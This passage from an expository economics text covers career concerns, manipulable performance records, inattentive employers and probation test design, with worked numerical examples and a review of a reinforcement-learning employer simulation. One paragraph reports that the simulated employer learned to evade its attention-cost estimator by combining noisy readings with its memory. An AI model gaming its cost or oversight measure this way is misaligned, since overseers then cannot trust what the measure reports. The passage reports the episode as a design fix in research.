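which is 0.82 with δ at 0.9. If drift adds only 0.1 a year, the attention weight falls to one sixth, but effort falls only to 0.60. An inattentive employer takes a long time to notice good work but also remembers it for a long time, so a worker with a long career loses much less from the inattention than one with two years. If the worker does not discount the future at all, effort is 1, the efficient level, whenever the employer pays any attention.

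Holmstrom found Fama to be right in a case that requires a patient, risk-neutral worker and output that rises linearly with ability and effort. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of Holmstrom's article and found that its results do not change qualitatively.

### Avoiding the evidence

A worker can also shape the employer's belief by preventing evidence from arising. Suppose a manager has an even chance of being talented and can propose one of two investments. The first succeeds 90% of the time under a talented manager and 10% of the time under an untalented one. The second succeeds 60% and 40% of the time, respectively. Both succeed half the time overall, so they are worth the same to the firm if their payoffs are the same. But the outcome of the first moves the firm's belief that the manager is talented to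 90% or 10%, while the outcome of the second moves it only to 60% or 40%.

The average belief afterwards is 50% either way. Holmstrom pointed out that a manager who dislikes risk therefore prefers the second investment to the first, and prefers no investment to either. The manager can tell the firm that nothing worthwhile came up, and the firm cannot prove otherwise. Paying more attention doesn't help the firm, because it has no information to examine.

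The problem gets worse if only the manager knows how good the project is. Suppose a talented manager succeeds with probability $s$, which varies evenly between 0 and 1 across projects, while an untalented one succeeds half the time. Success earns the firm 1 and failure loses it 1, so the manager should invest whenever $s$ is above 0.5. A firm that expects this judges the result as if $s$ were 0.75, the average for such projects. A manager whose project has an $s$ of 0.6 then looks worse on average after investing than after doing nothing, and so does not invest. Managers invest only when $s$ is above 0.75, and the firm comes to expect an average of 0.875. This repeats until nobody invests, even if managers do not mind risk.

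Holmstrom mentions forces that can instead encourage managers to take risks. If pay rises more than proportionally with perceived talent, managers gain from risky tests of that talent. Managers who know that the firm undervalues them may also take risks to prove their talent.

### When it is worth watching effort

In the two-year model, an employer who observes a worker's output learns nothing more about ability by also checking how hard the worker tried. Attention is useful only if it reduces uncertainty, and the employer already knows that effort is 0.45 and has subtracted it from output.

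The entropy cost of watching something already known is also zero, which raises the same difficulty that Ravid found in bargaining. An employer could claim to watch effort perfectly at no cost and subtract whatever they saw. Extra effort would then not improve the worker's reputation, so the worker would make no effort, and the employer would be right to expect none. Either Ravid's condition on equilibria or the cost function of Denti and colleagues rules out this costless monitoring, and effort returns to 0.45.

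Observing effort helps an employer judge ability when effort varies among workers in ways the employer cannot predict. Suppose output is the sum of ability and effort, and the employer observes output exactly. Ability has a variance of 1, and effort has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to ability. A worker who produces one unit more than average is probably both abler and harder-working, so the employer's estimate of their ability rises by 0.8. The average squared error of the estimate is 0.2, which the employer could eliminate by learning each worker's effort exactly.

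By the attention formula, the employer watches effort only if λ is below 0.4. If seeing output also required attention, the employer would watch it for any λ below 1.6, because output removes four times as much of the squared error. At λ = 0.2, the employer's attention weight on effort is 0.5. An extra unit of effort then raises the estimate of ability by 0.4 instead of 0.8, because the employer attributes more of the output to effort. Watching effort therefore weakens the worker's incentive when the only reward is to appear able, although it would strengthen the incentive under a contract that pays for effort.

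Two exercises in Liang's notes show that other kinds of information can raise or lower effort. When the variances of ability and noise are both 1, effort is 0.5. If the employer also gets a signal of ability as accurate as output, such as a reference, output matters less and effort falls to 0.33. If the employer instead gets an equally noisy signal of the worker's luck, such as whether they had help that day, output becomes a better measure of ability and effort rises to 0.67.

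### Colleagues and bonuses

Colleagues' results can also provide information about a worker. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) studied how an employer should use them in ratings. Suppose two colleagues' abilities have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same people recruited and trained them, and all variances are 1. If future employers see only a worker's own output, they give it a weight of 0.50 when estimating the worker's ability. If they see both outputs, they give the worker's own output a weight of 0.47 and the colleague's 0.13. Without discounting, the worker's effort equals the weight on their own output, so effort is lower when employers see both.

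In this example, the best confidential rating ignores the colleague's output. Yildirim shows that the best rating gives a worker some credit for a colleague's success when output is noisier, and marks the worker down for it when output is more precise. With a noise variance of 4, the best rating raises effort only to 0.204, from 0.200 under a rating based on the worker's own output alone.

Yildirim also finds that publishing everyone's ratings can never raise effort and may lower it, because each employer can use the ratings of a worker's colleagues. The principal therefore prefers confidential ratings, while agents prefer public ones because their expected wages are the same either way and they work less hard with public ones. Yildirim links this to disputes over pay secrecy, which employers tend to want and legislators have tried to restrict.

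In Holmstrom's model, effort adds the same amount to everyone's output, so the employer learns as much about ability from a hard worker as from a lazy one. Gan and Li (2026), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, drop this assumption. Suppose anyone who shirks succeeds at a project 20% of the time, while effort raises this to 80% for an able worker and 40% for a less able one. Half of all workers are able, effort costs 1, and being known to be able is worth 3 more than being known to be less able.

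If the market expects effort, success raises the probability that the worker has high ability to two thirds, and failure lowers it to one quarter. That difference is worth 1.25 to the worker. Effort raises the average chance of success by 0.4, so reputation covers 0.5 of the effort cost of 1, and a bonus of 1.25 for success covers the rest. If the market expects shirking, success doesn't change its estimate of the worker's ability, so the bonus has to be 2.5. With a bonus between 1.25 and 2.5, the worker will make the effort if the market expects it and may not otherwise.

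Gan and Li show that an employer who wants to rule out shirking should offer a spread of bonuses between these two figures to workers who look alike. Those offered the most will work whatever the market expects. The market knows this and treats success as some evidence of ability, so slightly smaller bonuses are enough to motivate the next workers, and so on down the scale. If outsiders can see individual bonuses, this fails and every worker must be offered 2.5.

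### When the employer is misled

In the two-year model, all workers manipulate their records by the same amount, so the employer can subtract it. The employer is misled when workers differ in how easily they can improve their records. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, call this ease a worker's gaming ability, and call the record the worker would have without manipulation their natural action. Stronger incentives make records more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

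Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, asked what weight someone should put on such a record if they want to judge the natural action accurately. Suppose an employer's estimate rises by β for each unit of the record. Improving the record by $b$ costs a worker $b^2/(2\gamma)$, where γ is their gaming ability, so they choose $b = \beta\gamma$. The natural action here is the worker's ability. If ability and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the record is 1 + β². Ability accounts for 1 of this, so the best weight to put on the record, given how workers behave, is 1/(1 + β²). The employer is in equilibrium when the weight they use is also the best one:

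$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}.$$

The solution is 0.68. An employer might start with a weight of 1, because records were accurate before anyone had a reason to game them. If the employer then revised the weight every year, it would go to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and gradually settle at 0.68.

The average squared error is $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$. The first term arises because the estimate responds too little to true ability, and the second because part of the estimate reflects gaming.

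| Employer's policy | Weight on the record | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the record | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Uses the record as well as possible afterwards | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Expects no gaming | 1 | 1.00 or more |

At a weight of 0.68, the employer is right about workers on average but wrong about individuals. The employer cannot tell a worker whose gaming ability is one unit above average from an average gamer who is 0.68 better at the job, because their records are the same. An employer who wrongly expects no gaming is deceived in the full sense, and also overestimates workers in general by their average gaming ability, which is why the error in the last row can be more than 1.

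The employer does better by promising to use a weight of 0.59. Because 0.68 is the best weight for the records workers produce in response to it, lowering it slightly does almost no harm, but it reduces gaming, which makes every record more accurate. The promise is hard to keep, though. Once workers have responded to a weight of 0.59, the employer would do best to use 0.74. In a competitive market, rivals who use the records fully will also judge workers better than an employer who keeps the promise. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that maintaining the lower weight might require government intervention, or even collusion.

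Inattention also lowers the weight but does not have the same benefit. At λ = 0.3, an employer in this example who cannot make promises gives the record a weight of 0.59, so workers game it exactly as much as under the promise. But the average squared error is 0.41, worse than with full attention, because the inattentive employer adds reading errors, while an employer who commits reads the record accurately and then discounts it. The two policies do equally well only on workers' costs of gaming, which are a quarter lower under both than at a weight of 0.68.

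In their 2019 article, Frankel and Kartik noted that showing records to more people can make the records less useful to those who already see them. If a second employer starts to use the record in the example, so that workers gain twice as much from improving it, both employers end up giving the record a weight of 0.5, and the error rises from 0.32 to 0.50.

These results assume that the employer cares only about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik find that if gaming ability is itself useful in the job, as skill at selling oneself may be for a salesperson, the case for a lower weight weakens and can reverse.

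### The rat race

Holmstrom compared the worker who must keep up the expected effort to someone in a rat race. Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, had already used this phrase for a different problem, in which workers know their own ability and the employer can see how hard they work. In his example, able workers choose an assembly line that runs faster than they would like, because on a slower line they would have to share the output with less able workers.

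*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied the idea to large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote associates who will keep working hard, and they judge this partly by the hours associates bill. Suppose $h$ units of work are worth $h$ and cost an ordinary associate $h^2/2$ but a driven one only $h^2/3$. Value minus cost is highest at 1 unit for the ordinary associate and 1.5 for the driven one. Suppose also that associates receive the value of their work and that a partnership is worth another 0.5 to either kind.

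If the firm promoted everyone who did 1.5 units of work, ordinary associates would do it too, because they would end up with 0.875 instead of 0.5. The firm has to require 2 units to deter them. Driven associates then do 2 units, a third more than the best amount, only to show that they are not ordinary. The extra work leaves each of them 0.08 worse off, which they accept because the partnership is worth more. Landers and colleagues found evidence of such overwork in data they collected from two large firms.

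Partners do learn about associates from their long hours, whereas everyone makes the same effort in Holmstrom's model. A firm that stopped looking at hours would end the race but could no longer tell the two kinds of associate apart. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* offers another reason for the long hours at law, consulting and accounting firms and investment banks. In its account, heavy workloads and rules that dismiss anyone not promoted help a firm find out sooner who would make a good partner. Both explanations predict that associates will work very long hours before promotion, so long hours alone are not evidence for one over the other.

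## A simulated employer who pays for attention

Most of the models so far are small enough to solve by hand, with one worker, one or two periods and one or two things to watch. A real supervisor may have to set pay for four people every week, and can check each person's output or effort. Mu and colleagues argue that such cases quickly become too hard to solve, because the value of attention depends on its cost and on how workers behave when they expect to be watched. So they simulated the employer and the workers on a computer.

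Mu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The employer's reward is profit minus the cost of attention. They do not specify in advance what the employer will look at, so any pattern of inattention results from the training.

### Estimating the cost with a classifier

Mu and colleagues use a classifier, a second program that learns to sort examples into two groups, to estimate the mutual information between what the employer observes and what the employer does. Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probability of every possible observation and action, which is impractical in all but the smallest simulations.

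They run the simulation and record each observation with the action that followed it. Then they shuffle the records to pair each observation with an action from another occasion. The classifier receives a pair and estimates the odds that it is real rather than shuffled. If the employer ignores the observations, the two sets look alike and the classifier does no better than chance. The more closely the employer's actions follow the observations, the easier it is to tell real pairs from shuffled ones.

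Suppose output is high half the time, and the employer's pay matches it nine times in ten. High output with high pay makes up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so the odds that such a pair is real are 1.8 to 1. High output with low pay makes up 5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so the odds are 0.2 to 1. The average logarithm of the odds, over all real pairs, is

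$$0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.37,$$

which is exactly the mutual information between output and pay. The simulation charges the employer λ times the logarithm for each decision. A matching decision costs 0.59λ and a mismatch brings a refund of 1.61λ, so the charges are right only on average. Mu and colleagues found that one sample per decision was enough for training.

A module between each information source and the employer's decision adds random noise to the observation, and training determines how much. Each module has its own classifier and its own price, so looking at output can cost more than looking at effort. The noisy readings feed a recurrent neural network that serves as the employer's memory, and the wage depends on both the readings and the memory.

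The classifiers also need access to the memory. Without it, the employer learned to use readings that looked almost uninformative but revealed the original observations when combined with the memory, and so got the information at almost no cost. Mu and colleagues also set the classifiers to learn ten times as fast as the employer, so that the estimated cost would keep up with the employer's changing behaviour.

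### One worker, one period

The first experiment follows the case Mirrlees described, where the employer chooses how accurately to measure output. The employer announces a pay schedule that sets an average payment for each level of output and an amount of random variation around it. The variation represents the employer's uncertainty about output. The worker then chooses an effort level. Output equals that level 70% of the time, and large differences between the two are less likely than small ones.

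The worker chooses each effort level with a probability given by the logit formula, and so does not always choose the best one. One number in the formula sets how strongly the worker responds to payoffs. If one effort level is worth 0.5 more than another, the worker is 4.5 times as likely to choose it when this number is 3, and 12 times as likely when it is 5.

Mirrlees had found that the best schedule has the form

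$$w(z) = \max(Az + B,\; C)^{1/\rho},$$

where $z$ is output, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants, and ρ is the worker's risk aversion, which is 2 here. Pay is the same for all low outputs and then rises, by less and less for each extra unit. This formula fitted the simulated schedules with an r² of at least 0.98, meaning that it accounted for at least 98% of the variation in average pay, however responsive the worker was.

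That result is less impressive than it looks, because Mu and colleagues fitted all four numbers to the data, and a curve with that much freedom will match most smoothly rising schedules. A stricter check is whether the fitted ρ is 2. It was 2.19 when the worker's responsiveness was 5, and it tended to be higher for more responsive workers. There was no reason to expect an exact match, because Mirrlees's employer paid for accuracy by a different formula.

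A second check compares the mutual information cost with entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards a program for acting more randomly. An employer can always pay nothing whatever the output, which takes no attention, so inattention should never push profit below what that policy earns. Profit fell towards this level as λ rose with the mutual information cost, but fell well below it with entropy regularisation, because that technique penalises any departure from uniformly random pay, even one that takes no attention.

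Mu and colleagues then compared schedules at λ = 0, 1 and 3, and found that they became flatter as the cost of attention rose. The schedules for responsive and unresponsive workers were nearly the same at λ = 0 but quite different at λ = 3. The schedule for unresponsive workers flattened sooner because an employer gains little from a finely graded schedule if the worker hardly reacts to it.

Profit fell as attention became costlier, but the worker's utility could rise, and it rose over a wider range of costs when the worker was more responsive. The worker cannot keep gaining indefinitely, because an employer who stops attending pays the worker nothing. The worker probably gains for the same reason as in the earlier bonus example, where worse measurement forces the employer to offer a larger bonus.

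### Four workers, five periods

The second experiment has one employer and four workers, whose abilities come at random from five levels. Abilities stay fixed for the whole episode, which lasts five periods in the main results. In each period, the employer sets an hourly wage for each worker. The worker sees it and chooses how many hours to work and how much effort to make. Output is

$$y = h(\theta + e),$$

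where $h$ is hours, θ is ability and $e$ is effort. An hour of work by someone with ability 2 who makes 2 units of effort therefore produces as much as an effortless hour from someone with ability 4.

The employer sees the hours and the team's total output for free, and can pay to see each worker's output and effort, which are priced separately. Effort makes each hour more unpleasant for the worker and adds nothing to this period's pay, since the wage is already set. The only reason to make an effort is that the employer may mistake the extra output for ability and offer a higher wage next period.

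An employer without competitors still wants to pay more able workers more, because their hours are worth more. Suppose a worker's utility is twice the square root of income minus the hours worked, a simple case of the formulas Mu and colleagues use. The worker then chooses hours equal to the hourly wage $w$, and gets utility equal to $w$. If learning the worker's ability $\theta$ takes no effort, the employer earns $w(\theta - w)$, which is highest when the wage is half the worker's ability.

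The trained employer's attention was highest in the first period and then fell, because abilities do not change and the employer can use early information for the rest of the episode. First-period attention was higher when the episode was longer. The employer also watched effort less when output was costly to observe, since effort reveals little about ability if output is uncertain. Mu and colleagues averaged the results over 20 training runs.

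### Ignoring output

When attention to individual output became more costly, wages for workers of different abilities moved closer together and profit fell. Workers' average utility rose, with gains for the least able and losses for the most able.

Most of this follows from the simple case above. Suppose one worker has ability 2 and another has ability 4. An employer who knows which is which pays them 1 and 2, so total output is 10 and profit is 5. An employer who cannot tell them apart pays both 1.5. Output then falls to 9 and profit to 4.5, because the abler worker puts in fewer hours and the less able one puts in more. The less able worker's utility rises by 0.5 and the abler one's falls by 0.5, so the average stays at 1.5. If each extra hour were more tiring than the one before, equal wages would raise average utility.

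Average wages also rose in the simulation. Mu and colleagues suggest that the employer pays more to be safe, because overpaying a less able worker costs less than underpaying an abler one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best single wage in the example is exactly the average of the two separate wages. The same holds whenever hours rise as a power of the wage, as they do under their formulas, if effort stays the same. The rise must come from something in the repeated setting. One possibility is that higher wages bring longer hours, which make differences in ability show up more clearly in output.

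### Ignoring effort

A higher cost of attention to effort had nearly the opposite effects. Workers of every ability increased their effort by similar amounts, and wages barely changed. Output and profit rose, and workers' average utility fell.

Mu and colleagues explain this by imagining two workers, one less able and one more able. In an example with the same numbers, the employer knows that one worker has ability 2 and the other has ability 4, but not which is which. The employer sees each worker's output and hours but not their effort.

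| Effort in the first period | Output per hour, less able worker | Output per hour, abler worker | Later wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither makes any | 2 | 4 | 1 and 2 |
| Only the less able worker makes 2 units | 4 | 4 | 1.5 each |
| Both make 2 units | 4 | 6 | 1 and 2 |

If neither worker makes an effort, output shows who is abler. The less able worker can hide the difference by making 2 units of effort, which raises their own later wage by 0.5 and lowers the abler worker's by 0.5. If the abler worker then makes 2 units too, output shows the difference again and wages return to where they started, but both are working harder. Both would be better off if neither made an effort, but if the abler worker stopped alone, the two would look the same and the abler one's later wage would fall to 1.5. The less able worker could stop alone without losing pay, because the employer in this example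 knows that one of the two has ability 2. If both stopped, the less able worker would gain by starting again. In the simulation, abilities come at random from five levels, so a worker who makes less effort can also be mistaken for someone less able. If the employer watched effort, it would not mistake the less able worker's extra output for ability, and the escalation would never begin.

We can't tell from this argument how hard they end up working. The less able worker could add another 2 units, and the more able one could pull ahead again. The escalation ends when the wage a worker could win with a little more effort no longer makes up for that effort.

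### The career-concerns prediction

In the two-year version of Holmstrom's model, effort settles at δξ, the discount factor times the attention weight. Even a single worker can be caught in the trap, because the employer's expectation takes the rival's place. Mu and colleagues call their result a signalling equilibrium, but it is closer to signal-jamming, since the workers' effort is hidden.

The two approaches agree on most points. In both, the incentive disappears in the last period, when there is no later wage to influence, and hidden effort has no effect on pay if the employer ignores output. In the simulation, the price of watching effort stopped mattering when individual output was also costly to see.

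They also agree about the effect of observing effort. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) shows when an extra piece of information weakens a worker's incentive. It does so if effort moves the information in a direction that an employer who already knows output would read as bad news about ability. A report of high effort fits this description, because the same output with more effort implies less ability.

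In Holmstrom's model, though, the employer can work out everyone's effort and gains nothing by watching it. The simulated employer did watch effort when the cost of attention was low, likely because effort in the simulation is never fully predictable. Mu and colleagues rewarded both sides for some randomness to encourage them to explore. This probably also explains why the simulation did not settle on the free threats that are a problem in Ravid's bargaining game, since checking something uncertain always has a cost.

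The largest difference is in who gains from the extra effort. Holmstrom's employers compete for workers and pay in advance for the effort they expect. If effort produces 1 per unit, a worker who makes 0.9 units receives 0.9 for effort that costs 0.41. Mu and colleagues' employer has no competitors and keeps nearly all of the gain. When they write that the workers work harder "essentially for free", this reflects the employer's market power as well as the employer's inattention. (Even a lone employer has some reason to raise wages when hours become more productive, so it is a little surprising that wages barely moved.)

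### An employer who would rather not look

Profit is higher when the employer ignores effort, but Mu and colleagues explain that the employer still watches it because, within an episode, the employer benefits from judging ability correctly. Ignoring effort raises profit only because workers expect to be ignored. A high price of attention helps the employer because workers then believe it won't look, much as overload helps Aghion and Tirole's superior.

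Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In his example, an adviser recommends one of two actions, A or B, and each is equally likely to be right. Half of advisers are good and half are bad. Good advisers always recognise when A is right but have to guess when B is, and bad advisers always guess. Recommending A is therefore a sign of ability. If the principal sees what the adviser recommends, an adviser who thinks B is right has a reason to say A anyway. At best, the principal then gets the same recommendation every time, which is right half the time. If the principal sees only whether the decision worked, the adviser says what they think and is right five times in eight.

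Prat concludes that seeing the consequences of an action helps a principal, while seeing the action itself can hurt. The simulation shows the same pattern, with output as the consequence and effort as the action. But the principal in Prat's example also learns nothing about ability from seeing the action. Mu and colleagues' employer judges ability better by watching effort, and loses only the extra work.

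The employer's temptation to look also raises a problem for the simulation. Mu and colleagues define the employer's task as finding the most profitable behaviour, given that workers will respond to it as well as they can. An employer who can see effort for free could always ignore it, so the solution to this task must earn at least as much when seeing effort is free as when it is costly. The trained employer earned less when it was free, so the training did not solve the task as stated. It seems to have reached something closer to an outcome without commitment, in which each side adapts to what the other currently does. That may well describe real employers better. The one-period experiment avoids this problem because the program calculates the worker's response to each pay schedule directly.

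### Did the training reach an equilibrium?

The outcome may not be any kind of equilibrium. Mu and colleagues do not report testing whether the employer or a worker could have done better by changing strategy alone. Their 20 runs used different random starting points, so the averages do not depend on one lucky run, but training could still reach the same non-equilibrium outcome each time.

Two of the three researchers took up this question in another paper. Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated consumers, firms and a government. They wrote that no existing theory guarantees that this kind of training reaches an equilibrium. They also found that agents who learn independently often fail to learn anything sensible, because each one's experiments keep changing the others'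 rewards, so they trained the types of agent in stages. To test whether the result was close to an equilibrium, they then retrained one type at a time, with the rest held fixed, and measured how much it could gain. This test is imperfect, because the retraining may miss a better strategy.

Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, compared two ways of training a simulated economy. In one, all agents learn at once. In the other, each learns a best response while the rest keep to fixed strategies, and the program recalculates the equilibrium among all the strategies found so far. The second method left agents with less to gain from switching to the alternative strategy, and households worked longer at the firms where they were more skilled. This is a reason for caution about the repeated experiment, where the employer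 and the workers learned together. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) describes an algorithm that checks whether learned strategies are close to an equilibrium.

The finding about effort is more credible than it would be from the training alone, because the same result follows independently from Holmstrom's model. The rise in average wages lacks this independent support.

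### Assumptions that matter

The two-worker argument depends on effort substituting perfectly for ability in each hour of work. If both workers add 2 units of effort, the gap in output between an ability of 2 and an ability of 4 is still 2. Suppose instead that output per hour is ability times effort. When both workers raise their effort from 1 to 2, the gap in their output grows from 2 to 4, so ability becomes easier to see. Holmstrom considered a case of this kind and found that workers whom the market thinks able work too hard and the others do too little. Dewatripont and colleagues add that such models can have several equilibria. A simulation might reach any of them, depending on where training starts.

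The workers in the simulation have no attention cost, which Mu and colleagues chose to isolate the effects of the employer's inattention. But each training run also covers about 31 million episodes, which gives the workers ample time to discover what the employer overlooks. Real workers have one career, and they may misjudge how closely anyone is watching. If they believed that the employer saw their effort, they would have no reason to join the race.

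The simulation also uses no human data, and it relies on the mutual information cost, which did poorly in the laboratory tests described earlier. Mu and colleagues warn against using their results for real decisions.

### Work since 2022

No one appears to have replicated either experiment. The journal version, *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Simulations Using Rationally Inattentive Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022), states the result about effort more generally: when the manager's attention costs more, the other agents take larger actions to compensate.

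*Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the journal version and studies simulated markets with imperfectly rational participants. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closer to employment. It trains a principal to offer contracts to several learning agents, with payments that depend on what all of them do, and supplies the kind of equilibrium theory that the repeated experiment lacks. However, its principal does not pay for attention. A useful next step would be to test the employer who pays for attention against workers trained to find the best response.

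## Choosing tests when agents can fake the evidence

Even an employer with unlimited attention may still learn little about a worker, because a more demanding test gives weak workers more reason to fake it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the employer deals with faking by putting less weight on a record that workers can game. An employer who designs the test can also choose what evidence to look for and how hard to look. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) worked out the best choice for an employer with a new worker on probation.

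### A worker on probation

Only the worker knows whether they are good or bad. At every moment the employer can hire the worker permanently, fire them, or keep them on probation. During probation the employer chooses a test with a pass rate and a fail rate. The pass rate is how often good performance produces proof of quality, and the fail rate is how often bad performance produces proof of poor quality. For a machine repairer, a pass might be a difficult repair done perfectly, and a failure a botched one. The employer hires after a pass and fires after a failure.

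Good workers always perform well. Bad workers perform badly unless they go to the trouble of imitating good ones, for instance by studying manuals every night. An imitator is as likely as a good worker to pass, and cannot fail. The employer does not see this effort and cannot make promises about future tests. The worker sees the current test before deciding whether to imitate.

In Cetemen and Dilmé's example, a good hire is worth 1 to the employer and a bad one −1. The worker gets 1 if hired and −1 if fired. If the unit of time is a year, the worker loses 1.6 a year while imitating, and the employer loses 0.25 a year during probation. Both discount the future at a rate of 1 a year, so a payoff a year away is worth 37% of the same payoff today.

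### Why the employer cannot test harder

Let $V$ be what staying on probation is worth to a bad worker, $p$ the pass rate and $f$ the fail rate. A bad worker who imitates for a short while might get a pass, which is worth 1 − $V$ more than staying on probation. They also avoid a possible failure, which would lose them $V$ + 1. Imitating is not worth its cost if

$$p\,(1-V) + f\,(V+1) \le 1.6.$$

Suppose $V$ is −0.44. A pass is then worth 1.44 to a bad worker, and avoiding a failure is worth 0.56. If the employer looks only for passes, at a rate of 1 a year, imitation brings in 1.44 a year and costs 1.6, so the bad worker does not imitate. At a rate of 1.2 it brings in 1.73, and the bad worker imitates. Both types then pass equally often, so the employer cannot tell them apart and has paid for probation in vain. The highest rate that deters imitation is about 1.11 if the employer looks only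 for passes, and 2.88 if it looks only for failures.

Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an "information budget", and it depends on both the cost of imitation and the bad worker's prospects. A bad worker who expects to be fired soon has little to lose by failing, so the employer can look hard for failures. If the worker's prospects are better, a pass brings less gain, and the employer can look harder for passes.

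If the two rates are equal, $V$ drops out of the condition, which becomes 2 × rate ≤ 1.6. So the employer can always use a balanced test with both rates at 0.8. A bad worker who faces this test until it produces a result has a value of −0.8/1.8, which is the −0.44 used above.

### Looking for passes or for failures

The employer's gain from testing and the budget used both rise linearly with each rate. The employer should therefore use the whole budget on whichever kind of evidence gives the larger gain per unit of budget, and divide it between the two only when those gains are equal.

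In the example, it is better to look for passes when the employer's belief that the worker is good is above 0.342 and for failures when it is below. A pass lets the employer hire a good worker now instead of later, which is worth 1 a year at this discount rate, and it saves the 0.25 a year spent on probation. A failure only saves the 0.25. At a belief of 0.342, looking for passes at the highest possible rate has a relative value of 0.342 × 1.108 × 1.25 = 0.47, and looking for failures has the same value, 0.658 × 2.88 × 0.25 = 0.47.

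| Belief that the worker is good | What the employer does | Effect of no news on the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Fires at once | – |
| 0.31 to 0.34 | Looks only for failures, at a rate between 3.2 and 2.9 | Rises |
| 0.34 | Uses the balanced test, with both rates at 0.8 | None |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | Looks only for passes, at a rate between 1.1 and 1.3 | Falls |
| Above 0.58 | Hires at once | – |

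Suppose the employer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the worker is good and looks for passes. Over the next six and a half months, 48% of good workers pass and no bad ones do, so a worker still on probation has a 0.52/1.52, or 0.34, probability of being good. The rate at which good workers pass falls from 1.27 to 1.11 a year, because the bad worker's prospects get worse and a pass becomes more tempting to fake. The employer then uses the balanced test until it produces a result. On average, a good worker spends just over a year on probation and a bad one 1.8 years. When the employer starts by looking for failures, good workers wait longer than bad ones.

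In this equilibrium, the employer makes the right decision about every worker who goes on probation. An employer who looked for passes and planned to fire the worker if none had come by a certain point would soon want to change the plan. Close to that point, a bad worker would expect to be fired anyway and would lose almost nothing by failing, so the employer could look very hard for failures without prompting the bad worker to imitate a good one. The employer would prefer this to firing a worker who might be good.

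With a prior of 0.5, hiring or firing at once is worth 0 to the employer, and probation is worth 0.105. Whether probation is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to imitate a good worker. If imitation cost 1 or less, the employer would hire or fire at once, whatever its belief about the worker. If imitation cost between 1 and 1.5, the employer would look for passes and never for failures alone. The employer never looks for passes alone if probation costs it at least 0.5 a year and imitation costs more than four times as much as probation.

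### The same employer without manipulation

To see how much of this comes from faking, Cetemen and Dilmé removed faking from their model and gave the employer a fixed capacity to divide between looking for passes and looking for failures. The result is a case of the model in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018), in which someone divides limited attention between two sources of news before making a decision.

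Someone who can look for evidence only once does better to look for evidence against what they already believe. In one of Che and Mierendorff's examples, the decision maker gets 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. Each look lowers the payoff by 0.125 and finds the evidence 85% of the time if it exists. Suppose an employer thinks there is an 80% chance that a worker is good. If they look for a failure and keep the worker unless they find one, they have a 3% chance (0.20 × 0.15) of keeping a bad worker. If they look for a pass and fire the worker unless they find one, they have a 12% chance (0.80 × 0.15) of firing a good worker.

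This can change when the employer can look twice. If an employer who is 70% sure first looks for a failure and finds none, they become 94% sure and stop. With this strategy, they make the wrong decision 4.5% of the time. If they first look for a pass, they find one 60% of the time. Otherwise their belief drops to 26%, and they look for a pass again. They then make the wrong decision only 1.6% of the time overall, which is just enough of an improvement to justify the extra looks. Che and Mierendorff showed that people with no limit on the number of looks behave similarly. Those who are fairly sure look for contrary evidence and accept some mistakes, while those who are unsure look for confirming evidence and, if looking takes little enough effort, keep going until they find proof.

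The prior therefore affects how accurate the decision is, whereas under the entropy cost of rational inattention it has no effect as long as the employer looks at all. This is partly because, in Che and Mierendorff's model, what a source can reveal does not depend on what the person already believes.

Suppose the probation employer has a capacity of 4, which is more than any test in the equilibrium above requires. Without manipulation, this employer fires only below a belief of 0.06 and hires only above 0.79. Starting from 0.5, they look for passes at a rate of 4 and give up after eight months, mistakenly firing one good worker in 15. Probation is then worth 0.30 instead of 0.105. An employer who faces manipulation tests far fewer workers but judges those they test more accurately. The gap between 0.30 and 0.105 depends on the assumed capacity, since an employer who could test without limit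 would get 0.5.

### An employer who can promise

Cetemen and Dilmé also considered an employer who can commit at the start to a plan for testing and stopping. At a prior of 0.5, the best plan in the example is to look for passes at a constant rate of 1.6 and never fire anyone.

The employer can use the tougher test because they promise not to fire workers. Staying on probation forever is worth 0 to a bad worker, compared with −0.26 in the equilibrium without commitment, so passing gains them 1 instead of 1.26. The employer can therefore raise the pass rate from 1.27 to 1.6 without making imitation worthwhile. Good workers get a permanent job after seven and a half months on average. The plan is worth 0.135 to the employer, even though they pay for bad workers' probation forever.

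The employer will want to break this promise. After two years without a pass, there is only a 4% chance that the worker is good, and firing them would save money. But if workers expected the employer to break the promise, a pass rate of 1.6 would lead bad workers to imitate good ones. For priors between 0.27 and 0.34, the best plan is for the employer to look for failures as hard as they can and for passes at a rate of 0.44. The employer will then be tempted to hire without a pass, and must refuse to do so even when almost sure that the worker is good.

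### What the result depends on

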